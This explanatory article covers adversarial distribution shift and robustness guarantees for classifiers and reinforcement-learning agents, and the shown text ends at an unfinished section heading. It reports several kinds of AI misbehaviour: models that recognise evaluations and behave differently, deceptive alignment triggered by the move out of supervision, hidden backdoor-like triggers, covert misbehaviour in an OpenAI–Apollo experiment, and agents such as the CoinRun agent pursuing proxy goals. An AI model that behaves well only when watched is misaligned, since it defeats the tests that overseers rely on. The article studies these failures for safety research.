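# Adversarial distribution shift: guaranteeing an agent's behaviour when test inputs are chosen to differ from its training data

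## What does it mean for test inputs to be chosen against a trained agent?

In machine learning, developers fit a program to example inputs, then use it on inputs they did not collect. Any difference between the training inputs and the later ones is a distribution shift. The shift is adversarial when a person or another program chooses the new inputs to make the trained program fail. For example, a user might word a request to get past a chatbot's refusals, or a search program might look for a road scene that a driving system misreads. The problem is most serious for agents, which are programs that act over many steps, because one bad action can do damage that later good ones do not repair. However, most of the theory concerns classifiers, which only attach a label to each input.

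### Training, deployment and the usual promise

The training distribution, P, is the probability distribution that training inputs come from. The deployment distribution, Q, is the distribution of inputs the agent receives in use. Standard theory assumes independent sampling, meaning that each example is drawn from P, unaffected by earlier draws. It also assumes that Q equals P.

A classifier learns a rule that maps inputs to labels. An agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. It often learns this through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error guided by numerical rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both tasks as learning a correct function from inputs to outputs. An agent's inputs are states of its environment or histories of observations, and its outputs are actions. Training picks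 a function that scores well on the training data, so problems can arise whenever two functions score equally well on that data but differ on other inputs.

When the assumptions hold, the theory gives a guarantee about a rule's average error, which is the probability that the rule gets a fresh draw from P wrong. Given enough examples, the learner will very probably find a rule whose error is close to the lowest of any candidate rule. The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class of candidate rules is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

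For example, a class might contain the rules that answer "yes" inside some interval on a line and "no" outside it. With two points, an interval can cover both, neither, only the left one or only the right one, so all four labellings are possible. With three points, no interval covers the outer two without the middle one, so the class has VC dimension 2. For a class of VC dimension d, on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples suffice to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is within ε of the best in the class. The developer doesn't need to know P for this to work, but the test inputs must come from it.

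Suppose the right answer is "yes" only for numbers from 2 to 6, and every training number lies between 0 and 4. Answering "yes" only from 2 to 4 fits the training data, and so does answering "yes" only from 2 to 1,000. The first rule is wrong about 5 and the second is wrong about 50, so anyone who can choose the test input can make either rule fail. Even if the test inputs stay within the range of P, a rule that errs on one input in a thousand will err every time if Q contains only the inputs it gets wrong.

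Agents also violate the theory's assumption that inputs are independent draws, because their actions influence what they observe next. If the policy is fixed and every episode (one complete run) starts afresh, whole episodes can serve as the draws, and the guarantee then covers average reward per episode. Even that guarantee is lost if the agent keeps learning in an environment that doesn't reset. Shah and colleagues had an agent earn reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it stripped most copies of its environment bare, and so faced a scarcity of trees that it hadn't met when it was less skilled, even though nobody had altered the environment from outside.

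### Shifts that nobody chose

Hospital X-rays are the standard example of natural shift. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (guessing would score 0.5). The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

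Part of the reason was that the networks could use an image's hospital of origin as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one training hospital and 1.2% of those from the other, and networks could identify the hospital from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time. Sorting images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues evened out the pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals, the gap at Indiana disappeared.

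The damage is often smaller than that. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies of CT and MRI systems and found that AUC fell by a median of only about 0.03 outside the home institution, though in one study the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. How bad a shift looks depends heavily on the measure. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found that classifiers moved from one American hospital to another mostly kept their ability to rank cases, but their cut-offs for raising an alarm did not transfer. At the new site, the share of edema cases one network caught fell from 42% to under 1%, although it still ranked edema images well above the rest.

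A statistical guarantee can break in the same way. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) describes a detector of computer-generated X-rays with a threshold set so that it would flag 5% of genuine images from one collection. It flagged 59.4% of genuine images from a different collection.

These hospitals are a natural shift, because no one chose them for the harm they would do. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* discusses both natural and adversarial shifts. The best-known adversarial case is the jailbreak, an input designed to get a language model to help with something its training taught it to refuse. A new hospital exposes a network's weakness only by chance, whereas a jailbreaker tries one wording after another until one works. Plaut also distinguishes failures that involve no shift, such as faults that were present in training but too rare for anyone to notice,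 and harm that emerges from several agents that each behave safely alone.

### Who or what does the choosing

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* lists the parties that might be optimising against a system's designers: the AI they are training, other AIs, and other humans. A hostile human user has limited time and patience and usually wants one particular output. An automated search, or another AI system, can try far more inputs than a person. Developers run such searches on their own models to find failures before attackers do, but an attacker can run the same program.

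The learned model can itself be the adversary, without selecting any inputs, if it behaves well on inputs that look like its training data and badly on some others. Its failures then occur on inputs its developers did not check. The model needs only a trigger, some feature that distinguishes the two kinds of input. Plaut treats the change from "under supervision" to "outside supervision" as a distribution shift in its own right, the one that activates deceptive alignment, in which a model with some other aim acts as its designers wish as long as they are watching.

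There is evidence that current models notice such differences. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists models' awareness of being evaluated as a reason to trust some assessments less. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gathers the published findings. In one, Anthropic found internal signs that a model believed it was being evaluated on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

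Recognising a test is harmless if the behaviour stays the same. In an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about whether it was being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and introducing such reasoning reduced it. This is causal evidence that awareness of testing changes measured safety, but it doesn't establish whether any model has ever waited until after training to pursue an aim of its own.

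Averaging over more tests would not solve this problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One behaves well in every test-like setting and badly in every ordinary one, while the other behaves well half the time in both. If the scorer weights the two kinds of setting equally and reports only the average, both models score one half. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish this effect from distribution shift, arguing that the task stays the same and only its context changes. But the model observes the context, and if we count it as part of the input, the move from test to use is a change from P to Q like any other.

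### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also behave well only in training without recognising that it is being trained. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic demonstration, using CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and collects a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. It trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising moves. Plaut reports that by the end of training it collected the coin about 95% of the time.

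In all of those levels the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The experimenters then moved it to random reachable places. The agent still cleared gaps and dodged enemies as well as before, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had called for the same behaviour throughout training, and the agent had learned the second. Going right is a proxy goal here, which means an unintended goal that matches the intended one on most training inputs. Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of such a goal once conditions change.

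Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the wall, where coins had always been, by building levels with an end wall that it could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Yet its critic, the component that estimates future reward during learning, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so two parts of the agent had learned different proxies. The coin also had some effect on the agent's behaviour, since the agent picked up somewhat more coins than a player who could not see them would have hit by accident.

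Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. That is encouraging, but the experimenters knew which coincidence to break because they had created it. When they moved the coin, they acted as an adversary who already knew the agent's weakness. In a richer environment, nobody has a list of the coincidences.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have since studied whether behaviour of this kind follows a pattern. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, most of them on one object and then on a second. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. By giving each object a single score, they could predict which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of held-out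 pairs. Agents also continued to favour features of the first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked them.

It is harder to say in general which feature an agent will follow. Shape tended to matter more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. These experiments used small networks in toy environments, so the details may not generalise.

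### Benign and malign failures

Shah and colleagues produced two very different failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and accumulated negative reward. It could observe this reward as it came in, and could have avoided it by standing still.

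The alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew the corresponding distinction in 2018. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it does not know how to handle and performs poorly. In a malign failure, it still acts competently but pursues an unintended goal. Christiano counts a malfunction as benign even if it serves an outside attacker, which would cover a typical jailbreak, and he accepts that incompetence can be catastrophic when the stakes are high. Others may exploit a benign failure as they would a security hole, but it does not by itself push the world towards the system's own ends. By the same test, the CoinRun agent's failure is malign in form, although its only consequence was a missed coin.

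Christiano hopes for worst-case guarantees only against malign failures. He thinks ruling out every benign failure is neither necessary nor possible, whereas malign failures seem to him less likely to begin with and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case. His main reason is that gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that trains neural networks, makes a part of the network capable only if that part does something on the training inputs. The machinery behind a malign failure must therefore have already run harmlessly during training, so someone examining the network on ordinary training data has a chance of finding it. In CoinRun, for example, the agent moves past the coin using the same jumping and steering skills it used on every training level. The examiner might not understand what they had found, however, and Christiano's plan relies on an overseer considerably smarter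 than the model.

Christiano concedes that the distinction between the two kinds can also blur. A system might predict what a person wants, get it slightly wrong, and then search every available strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. The system's original mistake is a lack of knowledge, but the search leads it to pursue the wrong thing capably. He hopes the distinction would be clearer in systems built to stay open to human correction rather than to act optimally, but he calls that hope highly speculative.

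### What stays fixed

Most theorems in this area assume that only the inputs change, and that the correct answer to each input stays the same. This is reasonable for X-rays, since a given image either shows pneumonia or does not, whichever hospital took it. In real comparisons, however, the accuracy of the recorded labels can also differ. Chapagai and colleagues found that their networks scored better in Vietnam than at home. They suggest that the Vietnamese labels, agreed by five radiologists, were more accurate than the home labels, which software had extracted from written reports.

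The assumption is stronger for agents, because a shift may change how the environment responds to their actions as well as what they observe. The action that was best in training may then no longer be best, even in a situation that looks familiar. A theorem that assumes fixed answers covers an agent only where its observations are enough to determine what it should do.

A question can also have a fixed answer that the learner cannot work out from its training data. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on counters that held only mugs and ingredients, and now finds a vase in the way. Its training data are equally compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or unimportant. Under the theorems' assumptions, one of these is right, but the robot would need information from outside its training to learn which.

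## What standards of robustness can an agent be held to?

To call an agent robust in a meaningful way, we have to specify which inputs the adversary may choose and how to score the agent on them. Standards differ on both points, and two standards can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

Suppose an agent can meet three situations. In training, situation A comes up 99% of the time and situation B 1% of the time. Situation C never comes up, and it yields nothing whatever the agent does. The designers must choose between two policies:

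| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Best possible reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the formulas below, V(π, s) is the expected reward of policy π in situation s, and V(π, Q) is its average reward when situations come from the distribution Q.

### Average reward in training

The ordinary standard in reinforcement learning is V(π, P), the average reward of policy π on the training distribution P. Policy 1 scores 0.99 and policy 2 scores 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9495, so policy 1 is better by this standard.

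This standard gives the adversary no choice, because Q must equal P. It also barely constrains behaviour in rare situations. Policy 1 fails completely in B, but this lowers its score by only one hundredth of a point. Real training stops short of the optimum, so a fault can survive if it lowers the score by less than the remaining shortfall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this shortfall to explain how an agent can keep a proxy goal when the situations that would expose it are rare.

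### Every small change to a training input

For classifiers, the best-studied standard concerns perturbations, which are small changes to an input. A classifier f meets it if, for every training input x with correct label y, f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. The adversary can therefore choose only inputs within distance r of a training input. For images, the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often the largest change to any single pixel, or the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values. If r is small enough, the correct label should not change within that distance, so testers can score the altered images without asking a person to label them.

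Published robustness scores usually measure something weaker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the usual score is an average, the probability that a random input from the data has a misclassified point nearby, so a model that resists attack on 60% of inputs is still open to attack on the other 40%. The tester also has to find the worst perturbation, which is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Testers therefore rely on approximate searches, and a poor search makes a model look safer than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that were weaker than first reported. A certificate can replace the search with a proof, but the proof covers only the same small regions around the inputs.

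Robustness to small input changes is a standard that carries over poorly to agents. An agent acts on a long series of inputs, and a small change to one of them can lead it into situations unlike its training data. Many important shifts are also large. Moving the coin in CoinRun, for example, changes far more of the image than a perturbation limit would normally allow, yet it would hardly trouble a human player.

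### Attackers who do not stay close

Robustness to small perturbations became a popular standard partly because it was easy to study. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to introduce it, meant it as a toy problem whose solutions might generalise. In 2018 he, Gilmer and others reported that the solutions had not generalised. The group also looked for a real system in which an attacker would need to make a change no human could notice, and found no convincing case.

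The attackers that Gilmer and colleagues did find had more freedom. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film it off a television. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can compose the image from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. Papers on perturbations often cite an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over instead. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs even when there is no attacker.

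One experiment tested a model that classified handwritten digits, using a defence that nobody had managed to break within its perturbation limit. Changing only the background pixels left the digit readable but reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also worked well. This attack took a median of six tries to find an error and used no knowledge of the model.

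An attacker can even submit ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many perturbation defences make this attack easier because they increase the error rate on such inputs. Goodfellow disagreed on this point in the same paper, arguing that the number of errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them.

Evidence from real attackers supports the general criticism. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of people who slip explicit images past automatic filters with conspicuous tricks, such as laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture. An attacker can also work without a starting image. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) describes an image generator that makes pictures that classifiers mislabel but people label correctly. These pictures cut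 the accuracy of one certified classifier by 35.2%, although the attack used no knowledge of that classifier's design. The certificate was still valid, but it applied only to inputs near existing images.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with a much stricter standard, in which a single confident mistake would break a defence. An attacker could submit any image that a panel of human judges unanimously called a bird or a bicycle. The model had to answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, and it had to get at least 80% of a set of ordinary images right. The first defence to last 90 days would win half the prize money.

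The warm-up round of the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge used three fixed attacks. One standard network scored 100% on clean images but 1.6% against an attack on the pixels. A December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% against all three attacks. The project's page still describes the full contest as in preparation.

Abstaining matters because, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, an adversary with no limits can repeat any one error. A standard can account for this by counting errors only on inputs the model answers. It can also restrict the distributions from which the adversary may choose.

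### A neighbourhood of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation takes the second course. The designers choose a set U of distributions around P and look for the policy with the highest value of

min over Q in U of V(π, Q), where U = {Q : D(Q, P) ≤ r}.

Here D measures how far apart two distributions are. Work on classifiers uses the same formula with the signs reversed, to minimise the worst-case expected loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

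In the example, let U contain every mixture of A and B with up to 20% B. Both policies do worst at 20% B, where policy 1 earns 0.8 and policy 2 earns 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.94. Policy 2 now has the better worst case, but only because U is large enough. If b is the largest share of B that the adversary may choose, policy 1 earns 1 − b at worst and policy 2 earns 0.95 − 0.05b, so policy 1 is ahead again when b is below about 5.3%.

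The choice of D determines what kind of shift the adversary can make. Divergences compare probabilities situation by situation, adding up P(s) × φ(Q(s)/P(s)) over all situations for some function φ. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists two common choices: φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. A mixture with 20% B has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.43 from P and a chi-squared divergence of about 3.65.

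By either measure, a distribution that includes C is infinitely far from P, because C has probability zero in training. The adversary can therefore make rare situations common but can't introduce new ones. An earlier survey of the field, *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019), uses the word "popping" for cases where the worst distribution includes a situation that originally had probability zero. A standard that doesn't allow popping offers no protection against a kind of jailbreak that never appeared in training.

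The Wasserstein distance allows popping, which means giving probability to a situation that had none in the training sample. It treats a distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance. If C lies at distance 2 from A, moving 5% of the probability from A to C takes 0.1 units of work, so a radius of 0.1 permits it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains that a radius of zero gives the average over the training sample, and a large enough radius lets the adversary put all the probability on any one situation.

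*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compared the worst-case distributions from a Wasserstein set with those from a divergence-based set. In its numerical tests, the Wasserstein distributions looked more realistic. But Wasserstein sets depend on a sensible distance between situations. For images or text, this raises the same difficulty as small perturbations do, because a change that is easy for an attacker to make can be very large when measured in pixels.

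### When the environment may respond differently

Kuhn and colleagues' survey concentrates on single decisions. An agent acts repeatedly, so a shift can also change what its actions lead to. The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available, a reward for each step and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A robust MDP replaces the single table of transition probabilities with a set 𝒯 of possible tables. The aim is to find

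max over π of min over T in 𝒯 of V(π, T),

where V(π, T) is the policy's expected total reward under table T. The adversary may choose any table in the set, so it controls how the environment responds to the agent.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard for general sets of possible transitions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that even computing the worst-case reward of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Most methods therefore assume rectangularity, which means that the adversary chooses transitions separately in each state. A program can then guess the value of every state and repeatedly update each guess, using the choice of action that does best against the worst transitions available in that state, until the values settle.

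The rectangularity assumption makes the adversary stronger than it should be. If one unknown quantity, such as the grip of a robot's wheels, affects every state, a rectangular adversary can still choose a different bad value for it in each state. In one test in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the worst-case reward of an ordinary policy was 31.51 under a rectangular set and 35.63 under a set that linked the uncertainty in different states. Planning for the rectangular worst case raised the reward in that case to 38.69, but may have lowered it under other transition tables in the set.

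In the strictest form of rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for each action in each state. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that letting the adversary choose separately for each state, but not for each action, makes the model less conservative and typically gives better policies, although the best policy may then have to pick its actions at random.

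Memory can help an agent too. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state that gives none, and the agent then returns to choose again. The adversary decides beforehand which action is which and cannot change this later. An agent that ignores its past can do no better than toss a coin on every visit, while an agent with memory can toss once, learn which action is good, and pick it from then on. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's, the agent with memory is guaranteed an expected total of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the agent without it. An adversary that could switch the actions between visits would remove this advantage.

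### Worst reward and worst regret

The maximin standard drops the neighbourhood and lets the adversary pick any situation. The best policy is the one with the highest worst-case value, min over s of V(π, s). *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald. The rule cannot separate the two policies in the example, because both earn 0 in C. If every policy earns the lowest possible value in some situation, they all tie, however much they differ elsewhere. The paper describes the same problem when an adversary builds mazes to minimise an agent's reward. The adversary has every incentive to wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing useful from a maze it cannot solve.

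Minimax regret, which they trace to Leonard Savage, asks how much better the agent could have done. A policy's score is

max over s of [max over π′ of V(π′, s) − V(π, s)],

and lower is better. The adversary may still pick any situation, but it gains nothing from C, where no policy could do better. Policy 1 has a regret of 1 in B. Policy 2 has a regret of 0.05 in A and 0.1 in B, so its worst regret is 0.1 and it wins.

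Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists. The proof assumes that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and that the gap between the two is larger than the variation within either.

Regret also corrects for noise. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) consider a learner that guesses a number drawn from one of two sources and is scored by squared error. The first source always gives 0.1, and the second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner may guess 0.3 or 0.6. The expected losses on the two sources are 0.04 and 0.29 for a guess of 0.3, and 0.25 and 0.26 for a guess of 0.6. The guess of 0.6 has the smaller worst-case loss, but only because noise in the second source adds 0.25 to the expected loss of any guess.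 The guess of 0.3 has a much smaller worst-case regret, 0.03 against 0.21, when regret is measured against the better of the two guesses for each source.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where minimax regret seems to select the wrong rule. One rule has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4, and a third has losses of 0 and 1. Regret on the first distribution is measured against the third rule's loss of 0. Minimax regret then selects the first rule because its loss on that distribution is slightly lower than the second rule's, even though the second rule does far better on the other distribution.

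Minimax regret also compares policies only by their worst regret. A policy that earned 0.9 in both A and B would tie with policy 2, with a worst regret of 0.1, despite being worse in A and no better anywhere. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that training can stall for this reason, and they propose a refinement that keeps improving the agent in situations where its regret is below the worst. Regret is also harder to compute than reward, because the designers need to know or estimate the best possible result in every situation.

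### No catastrophe, even once

With an average, good results can make up for bad ones. For some failures that is unacceptable, so the strictest standard puts a limit δ on the chance that the agent ever causes a catastrophe:

max over Q in U of Pr(at least one catastrophe under π and Q) ≤ δ.

Under a worst-case standard, the adversary can put all its effort into a single moment, and the agent's good behaviour the rest of the time does not make up for a failure then. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), motivates this standard by arguing that a safety argument about average behaviour offers little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states.

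A low failure rate is a much weaker guarantee than it sounds. If an agent fails on average once in a million actions, and its failures are independent, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million actions. If earning 0 in B were a catastrophe in the example, Policy 1 would also have a 63% chance of causing one within 100 situations drawn from the training distribution, and an adversary could cause one immediately by choosing B.

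A system that does nothing may satisfy the limit, so designers also have to demand some minimum reward. They have to define exactly what counts as a catastrophe, too, and leave out disasters that no policy could have prevented. If the 0 in C counted, no policy could satisfy the limit against an adversary free to choose C.

### The price of caution

The main objection to worst-case standards is that they achieve safety by being too cautious. Kuhn and colleagues report this complaint about plain robust optimisation, which protects equally against every possibility in its set, however unlikely. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't depend on the drone's policy, so planning only for the worst wind may be needlessly conservative. In the two-policy example, choosing policy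 2 lowers average reward under training conditions by 0.0405, whether or not anyone attacks. AISI notes that, in practice, adversarial training can similarly harm a model's ordinary abilities.

Designers can sacrifice less ordinary performance by choosing a smaller set. Kuhn and colleagues explain that a set centred on the training data can shrink as more data arrive, until the robust answer matches the ordinary one. Shrinking the set makes sense when the uncertainty comes from too few samples of P. It doesn't help against an opponent, because designers can't learn what the opponent will send from more training data. The 2019 review describes a softer version that keeps ordinary expected loss as the objective and caps the worst expected loss over a series of nested sets.

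Abate and colleagues keep the worst-case criterion but add a tie-breaker. In their example, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, and the adversary may set ξ anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Every policy gets no reward at ξ = 0, so all of them tie in the worst case, although the second action is better for every other value. Among the policies with the best worst case, their method selects one that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every case the adversary can choose and better in at least one. The method takes little extra computation and keeps the full worst-case guarantee. However, it would not settle the choice between policies 1 and 2, because each does better than the other in some cases.

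Another reply is to ask how often attackers will appear. Goodfellow's part of the 2018 paper compares an undefended image classifier with a defended one that makes more mistakes on ordinary images. The defended model is the better choice only if attackers of the expected kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. A third model resisted attack better than the undefended one but was not the best choice at any frequency. The 5.3% threshold between policies 1 and 2 follows the same logic. Such calculations assume a fixed frequency, which may not hold because attackers have more reason to return once they know that an attack works.

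How much caution is justified also depends on who chooses the inputs and how much harm a failure would do. A jailbreaker, unlike the wind that buffets a drone, looks for weaknesses and can share a wording that works. Even against such an attacker, a weaker standard may be enough if failures do little harm. Gilmer and colleagues observe that companies often deploy malware detectors on the assumption that a determined attacker can fool them, because the detectors still catch less sophisticated attackers. AISI is concerned with settings such as medicine or automated AI research, where one error could do substantial harm.

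## Why does good behaviour in training not guarantee it later?

Good results in training are evidence about inputs drawn from the training distribution P. Several separate obstacles stop developers from extending that evidence to a distribution Q that an adversary chooses. Theorists have analysed most of these obstacles for classifiers. The negative results also apply to agents, because a classifier is an agent whose only actions are labels, but the positive results apply only with extra assumptions about how actions affect later inputs.

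### Many rules fit the same training data

Plaut's coffee robot had never encountered a vase, so it could not learn from its training data whether breaking one was bad. The same problem arises in any unseen situation if nothing restricts the candidate rules. Suppose there are N possible situations, each with a right answer of "yes" or "no", and the robot has learned the answer in n of them. Then 2^(N−n) rules fit the training data perfectly, and in each unseen situation half of them answer "yes" and half "no".

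Learning works because designers restrict the candidate rules, or because the training method favours some rules over others. If the candidates have a finite VC dimension and one of them is exactly right, then with enough data, every candidate that fits the data will very probably have an error of at most ε on the training distribution P. Any two of these rules disagree on a fresh draw from P with probability at most 2ε, but they may disagree on every input that P never produces.

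Plaut considers two solutions. The first is to train more broadly, for instance by putting vases on the counter. This solves the problem for vases, but nobody can list every object in advance, and the world keeps changing, so an agent may meet a situation that was not possible when it was trained. The second is to find a training method that always generalises correctly. Plaut accepts that AI systems sometimes generalise well beyond their data, but no method can extract information that the data do not contain. The robot also can't safely learn by experiment if it has no way to mend a broken vase.

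A learner may still pick the right rule. Brown and Young could usually predict which object their maze agents would favour, so the choice among rules that fit the training data is evidently not random. A robot whose training happened to favour leaving things intact would spare the vase. But its designers would need a reason to trust that preference, and the training score isn't one, because every rule that fits the data has the same score.

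### One known error is enough

A fixed rule that gets even one input wrong can have an error rate of 100% under the test distribution Q, because an adversary can repeat that input. This is true however low the rule's error rate is under the training distribution P.

Something similar can happen without an adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained before 2019 to read lung scans. It may miss the abnormalities caused by COVID-19, and during an epidemic it would keep receiving scans that show them.

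The argument assumes that the adversary has found an error. If a rule fails on one input in a million, someone who tries random inputs from P will need a million attempts on average to find one. But a guided search can be much faster, and attackers can share what they find.

Repeating an input also fails against a learner that is given the right answer after each mistake and remembers it. However, someone has to supply that answer, and the adversary can switch to a slightly different input. Many agents choose their actions partly at random, so a bad input may cause a failure only some of the time, but the adversary can keep trying it. If an input causes a failure 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

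### How far an error rate can stretch

An adversary with less freedom does less damage. Let W be the largest value of Q(x)/P(x) over all inputs x, which is the most that the shift multiplies the probability of any input. Then, adding up over the inputs that a rule h gets wrong,

error under Q = Σ Q(x) = Σ [Q(x)/P(x)] × P(x) ≤ W × (error under P).

For example, suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one question in a million. One question in 100,000 concerns a certain drug, and a pharmacy installs the chatbot to answer only those. Each such question is now 100,000 times as likely as before, so W = 100,000 and the bound on the error rate is 10%. The actual rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%, depending on how many of the chatbot's errors concern that drug. An adversary who can choose any Q with this W will reach the full 10% by making the questions the chatbot gets wrong 100,000 times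 as likely.

If Q includes an input that P never produces, W is infinite and the bound is useless. Goldwasser and colleagues note that guarantees for shifted inputs often exclude this case by assuming that every input possible under Q is also possible under P.

A different bound still works when a few inputs are new. The error under Q is at most the error under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. If 5% of the deployment inputs are entirely new and the rest come from P, the distance is 0.05, so the error rises by at most five percentage points. When P and Q have no inputs in common, the distance is 1, so this bound is useless too.

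Real shifts can come close to that extreme. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, networks could almost always tell which hospital an X-ray came from, so the two hospitals' images hardly overlapped. Neither bound would then give a useful guarantee for a classifier trained at one hospital and used at the other. The classifier might still work well, but showing that would require other evidence.

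For agents, small shifts can multiply over an episode. Suppose the policy is fixed, but at each step the new environment can make any observation up to twice as likely as it was in training. Over 20 steps, some sequences of observations can become more than a million (2^20) times as likely. A policy that failed in one in a million training episodes could then fail in every episode.

### What a clean test record can establish

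Developers don't know the true error under P either, and have to estimate it from tests. An agent that fails a random test with probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so an agent with a failure rate above about 3/n has less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. If an agent does pass them all, its developers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n.

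Three thousand clean tests support a failure rate of at most one in a thousand, and showing that it is at most one in a million takes three million. These figures apply only to the distribution the tests came from. If a shift makes inputs up to W times as likely, the bound after n clean tests becomes 3W/n. With W = 100,000, three million clean tests guarantee only that the failure rate is at most 10%, and lowering that to 0.1% would take 300 million.

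Each test of an agent has to be a complete episode, so running many tests takes a lot of resources. If the agent can recognise tests, passing them doesn't show how it will behave in use. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that a model may also have a trigger for bad behaviour that is impossible to detect before the model encounters it.

### An adversary who chooses points by bisection

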